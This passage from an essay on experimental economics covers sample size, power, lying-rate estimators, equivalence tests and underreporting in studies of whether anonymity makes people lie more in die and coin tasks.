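The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The formula divides by the square of the expected difference, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample. If participants' doubts about the procedure narrow the difference to 68.9% against 66.5%, as in the earlier example, the experiment needs about 6,000 people per condition.

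No anonymity experiment has come near this size. The envelope study had about 140 people per condition, and the online study had 79 and 55. The published power figures for the Lyon experiment, in which senders stood up in front of an observer, are based on 31 senders per condition and a baseline in which 52% lie. The chance of detecting a change was 54% for a change of 25 percentage points, 72% for 30 points and 87% for 35 points. The experiment could detect a 30-point change with more than 80% power only at a 10% significance level.

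Small samples also tend to exaggerate the effects that reach significance. With a standard error of 0.483, the online difference had to exceed about 0.95 points to be significant, which corresponds to an image share of 32%. If the true share were 15%, a study of that size would either miss the effect or estimate it at more than twice its true size. The estimate of 39% is not far above the 32% minimum, so it is probably too high.

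Choosing a better task helps more than increasing the budget. In the next table, γ stays at 4 and internal costs stay between 0 and 10, while the task and the number the experimenter compares vary.

| Task | What the experimenter compares | Identified | Anonymous | People per condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | Share of high reports | 65.3% | 70% | 1,550 |
| Six equally likely outcomes | Average report | 3.01 | 3.42 | 280 |
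| Six equally likely outcomes | Share of top reports | 27.1% | 41.7% | 160 |
| High draw one time in ten | Share of high reports | 24.6% | 46% | 75 |

The rare high draw helps because it leaves a large image concern for anonymity to remove, and the die task helps because anonymity also turns partial lies into full ones. By this reckoning, the envelope study had about a 73% chance of detecting the predicted rise in fives, from 27.1% to 41.7%. It found a rise from 29.3% to 32.9%. These calculations depend on the example's parameters, and an experimenter should repeat them for several values of γ before choosing a task.

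### Estimating how many people lied

The average report does not measure how many people lied. For a task with one good outcome, the usual estimate of the lying rate among people who did not draw that outcome is (*r* − *q*) ÷ (1 − *q*), where *r* is the share who report it and *q* is the chance of drawing it. If 60 of 100 people report heads, the estimate is that 20% of those who saw tails lied. For a die, an experimenter can pick a threshold and count everything above it as the good outcome. Counting 4 and 5 francs as good in the envelope study gives a lying rate of 37% when participants were identified and 35% when they were anonymous, each with a margin of error of about 12 points.

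The formula assumes that exactly half of the coins landed heads. Garbarino, Slonim and Villeval (2018), in *A Method to Estimate Mean Lying Rates and Their Full Distribution*, tried to correct for this by averaging over every possible number of true heads. If two of four people report heads, for example, the formula gives a lying rate of zero. But the true number of heads could have been zero, one or two, with relative weights of 1, 4 and 6. In these cases, 50%, 33% and 0% of the people who saw tails lied, so the weighted average is 17%.

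In *True lies*, Hugh-Jones (2019) found that the intervals this method produces are much too narrow. In his simulations, only 71% of its 95% intervals contained the true value. One fault is that the method ignores what can be learned about the coins from the reports. If ten out of ten people report heads, it uses the 1 in 1,024 chance of ten true heads to estimate a lying rate of 100%, with a 99% interval from 100% to 100%. But if five of the ten people were honest, all five must have seen heads, and the chance that the other five did too is 1 in 32.

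The other fault is conceptual, because the method estimates how many lies people told, while researchers usually want to know how many people would lie if they drew the bad outcome. If nine of the ten coins landed heads and the one person who saw tails lied, the rate of lies told would be 100%, but one person's choice is weak evidence of what the other nine would have done after seeing tails.

The narrow intervals also explain much of the method's apparent power. Garbarino and colleagues calculate that with 100 coin tosses and a true lying rate of 20%, their method detects lying 69% of the time, because it rules out complete honesty at 58 or more reported heads. But 100 honest people would report that many heads about 7% of the time, and a 95% interval should wrongly rule out honesty in this direction only 2.5% of the time. The conventional test requires 61 heads and would detect the same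 lying rate in about 46% of experiments.

Hugh-Jones recommends ordinary confidence intervals for samples of about 100 or more and suggests a Bayesian estimate for smaller ones. The Bayesian estimate starts from a range of plausible lying rates and updates it with the reports. For one published die experiment with 98 people, the Bayesian interval for the lying rate runs from 38% to 61%, compared with 45% to 54% from the earlier method. But his approach doesn't make small samples informative. With 100 coin tosses, it has 81% power to detect a lying rate of 25% and 21% power to detect one of 10%.

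Estimating the anonymity effect doesn't require these methods. If the experimenter assigns people to conditions at random, both groups face the same odds, and an ordinary test of the difference in reports already allows for luck. Checking whether the intervals for the two conditions overlap is a worse test. Garbarino and colleagues apply it to an experiment in which bankers reported coin tosses, and conclude that the significance test fails because the intervals overlap (0 to 17% and 10 to 39%). Yet bankers reminded of their profession reported significantly more winning tosses than the others, as Garbarino and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote.

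### Smaller lies and missing effects

An audience may change the size of lies more than their number. Harmon (2021) shows in *Measuring Individual Dishonesty Using (Repeated) Probabilistic Lying Games* that no general method can separate whether people lie from how much they lie using only reports with many possible values. A task with two outcomes isolates whether people lie, because every lie in it is a full lie. An experimenter could therefore run both kinds of task with and without anonymity. An effect that appears only in the task with many outcomes would suggest that people are disguising their lies.

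A narrower test for a single die task is to compare how many people in each condition chose the maximum, counting only those who claimed one of the top two payments. Among envelope participants who claimed 4 or 5 francs, 51% claimed 5 when identified and 58% when anonymous. The image model predicts a difference in this direction, but it could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.37), and reliably detecting a gap of that size would take about 1,350 people per condition. Sun and Papadokonstantaki noticed a similar pattern in their histograms, where identified people reported 8 or 9 rather than 10 more often than anonymous people did, but they did not test it separately.

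The photograph experiment gives a clearer answer because the experimenters knew what was in the envelopes. Among people who overclaimed, 62% asked for the full euro when anonymous and 35% when other participants could see their photo, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. But publicity may also have changed who overclaimed. If it mainly stopped the boldest liars from lying, the remaining liars would ask for the full euro less often even if none of them had told a smaller lie.

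Showing that anonymity has no effect requires a different test. The p-value of 0.969 in the envelope study means that the data give no evidence of a difference, but it doesn't show that there is none. In an equivalence test, the experimenter decides beforehand which effects would be too small to matter, then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. The usual rule is that the whole 90% confidence interval must fall inside the chosen limits.

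For the envelope study, that interval is about 0.30 francs either side of zero, or 19% of the identified shortfall. The study therefore passes if the experimenter is willing to ignore image shares of up to 20%, but fails if the limit is 10%. If the true effect is exactly zero, an experiment would need about 1,600 people in each condition to have an 80% chance of passing at the 10% limit. The experimenter has to set the limit before seeing the data, because afterward anyone can find one that the study passes.

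### People who report less than they drew

Nearly all of these estimates assume that nobody lies to their own disadvantage. Two studies cited by Garbarino and colleagues could check, because the experimenters knew the true outcomes. One found no underreporting at all. In the other, a die that secretly transmitted each roll by Bluetooth revealed 9 cases in 2,880. (An anonymity experiment could hardly use such a die, since it depends on participants being right to trust the procedure.)

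In the photograph experiment, however, 23 of the 318 participants (7%) claimed less than they were due. If they did so to look honest, underclaiming should be more common in public. It was slightly more common there (8.1% against 6.3%), but the difference is well within chance. Some people may have misread the task, for example by typing the 30 cents they had found instead of the 70 they were owed.

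If people underclaimed at this rate in a coin task, with 7% of those who drew heads reporting tails, the standard formula would understate the lying rate by 7 percentage points, so a true rate of 31% would look like 24%. The error cancels out of the anonymity effect if it is the same in both conditions. If people underclaim only when somebody can identify them, the error inflates the anonymity effect. The added difference is still a response to the audience, but the experimenter would mistake it for additional lying under anonymity. The lower limit on lies in the Zurich die task holds in either case, because if some people who rolled a 5 claimed less, the true number of false fives is above the limit.

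In *Lying to appear honest*, Barron (2019) designed a task that gives people a reason to underreport. One hundred students in Berlin rolled a red and a blue die together. Each had privately chosen one die to pay €2 per point, while the other paid 10 cents per point. As in Zurich, a 6 paid nothing. Someone who wants to claim €10 on the high-paying die might underreport the other, losing a few cents to make the large claim more believable.

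On the low-stakes die, 63% of participants reported a number worth 0, 1 or 2 points, compared with the 50% expected from honest reporting (p = 0.012). Half of the participants reported a high number on the high-stakes die and a low one on the low-stakes die, twice the expected rate. Barron concludes that people tell small lies against their own interest to hide larger ones. Standard image models do not predict this, because the high-low combination was so common that a rational audience should have trusted it less than two high numbers.

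The private choice of die allows a less surprising explanation. A participant who rolls a 1 on the expensive die and a 5 on the cheap one can decide afterwards that the dice were the other way round. The participant did roll both numbers, but the switch earns €7.60 more and leaves a low number on the cheap die.

| High-stakes die, low-stakes die | If everyone were honest | If 52% switch when it pays | Barron's participants |
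|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | 25% | 25% | 26% |
| High, low | 25% | 38% | 50% |
| Low, high | 25% | 12% | 11% |
| Low, low | 25% | 25% | 13% |

Switching by about half of the participants accounts for the first and third rows. The other two rows fit if about half of those who rolled two low numbers also exaggerated the expensive one. In this account, nobody gives up money to look honest. Some participants may have done what Barron describes, but the experiment is weak evidence that people underreport for the sake of their image. Having participants record which die is which before they roll would remove this alternative explanation. Running the task with untraceable reports would then show whether any remaining underreporting is meant for the experimenter.

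### Classifying individuals

The anonymity comparison can only describe groups. To find out how much one person's restraint depends on an audience, an experimenter would have to link that person's identified and anonymous reports, which would destroy the anonymity.

A single report reveals little about the person who made it. The standard formula, applied to one person and one coin toss, gives a lying rate of 100% for anyone who reports heads and −100% for anyone who reports tails. Harmon shows that these scores are right on average, so they can serve as the outcome in a regression. If researchers use them to predict something else, such as misconduct at school, the noise biases the estimated relationship towards zero. He suggests having each person play at least two rounds and using the score from some rounds as an instrument for the score from the others, which removes the part due to luck.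 But more rounds also make lies easier to spot. Someone who reports ten heads in a row is almost certain to have lied, so repetition raises the image cost that the experiment is meant to measure.

Von Loessl, Bühren and colleagues (2024), in *Would you lie about your mother's birthday?*, wanted a task in which a single report gives stronger evidence of a lie. They asked most of a representative sample of German household decision-makers for their mother's date of birth. The largest group had nothing to gain from the answer, while the others were offered a payment that depended on the date, usually 50 cents for each day of the month and 10 cents for each month. All but one of the versions with a payment paid only a randomly drawn tenth of the participants. Only about 2% of birthdays fall on the 31st, so a person who reports that date is far more suspect than one who reports a 5 on a die. Participants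 lied for real money, but only to a small extent. A determined researcher could also look up a birthday, so respondents may have been less sure than a die roller that nobody could catch them.

Schudy, Grundmann and Spantig (2024), in *Individual Preferences for Truth-Telling*, present what they describe as the first paid measure that captures each person's wish to be honest and wish to be seen as honest separately. According to an earlier conference abstract by Grundmann, Spantig and Schudy, *Heterogeneity in Individual Preferences for Truth-Telling*, the measure records what people intend, both about being honest and about being seen as honest, and leaves their actual reports unobserved. This avoids having to link two reports from the same person.

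Schudy and colleagues report that the measure predicts behaviour in other situations where people can lie, and that it sorts people into types whose proportions are fairly stable across samples. They also developed a two-minute survey version, which the German household panel (SOEP) included in 2023. Respondents read two hypothetical scenarios and said how they would react, according to the panel's description of the module, *Individual Preferences for Truth-Telling*.

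The survey version measures intentions rather than choices, and people lose nothing by answering it dishonestly. Someone who cares a great deal about looking honest has a motive to look honest to the interviewer too, so concern for image could be mistaken for private honesty. An older kind of questionnaire has had difficulty measuring concern for image. In *Why Are People Honest?*, people with higher scores for internal motivation reported more honestly in two experiments, one with online workers and one with managers. People with higher scores for external motivation reported no differently from others when there were no controls on reporting.

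That result may reflect the setting as much as the questionnaire, since external motivation should matter most when somebody is checking. Experimenters can test any such measure directly by varying anonymity. If the scores are accurate, people with a strong wish to be seen as honest should report much higher numbers when nobody can identify them, and people who mainly want to be honest should hardly change. The experimenter can collect the scores and the reports under the same screen name, so participants can stay anonymous.
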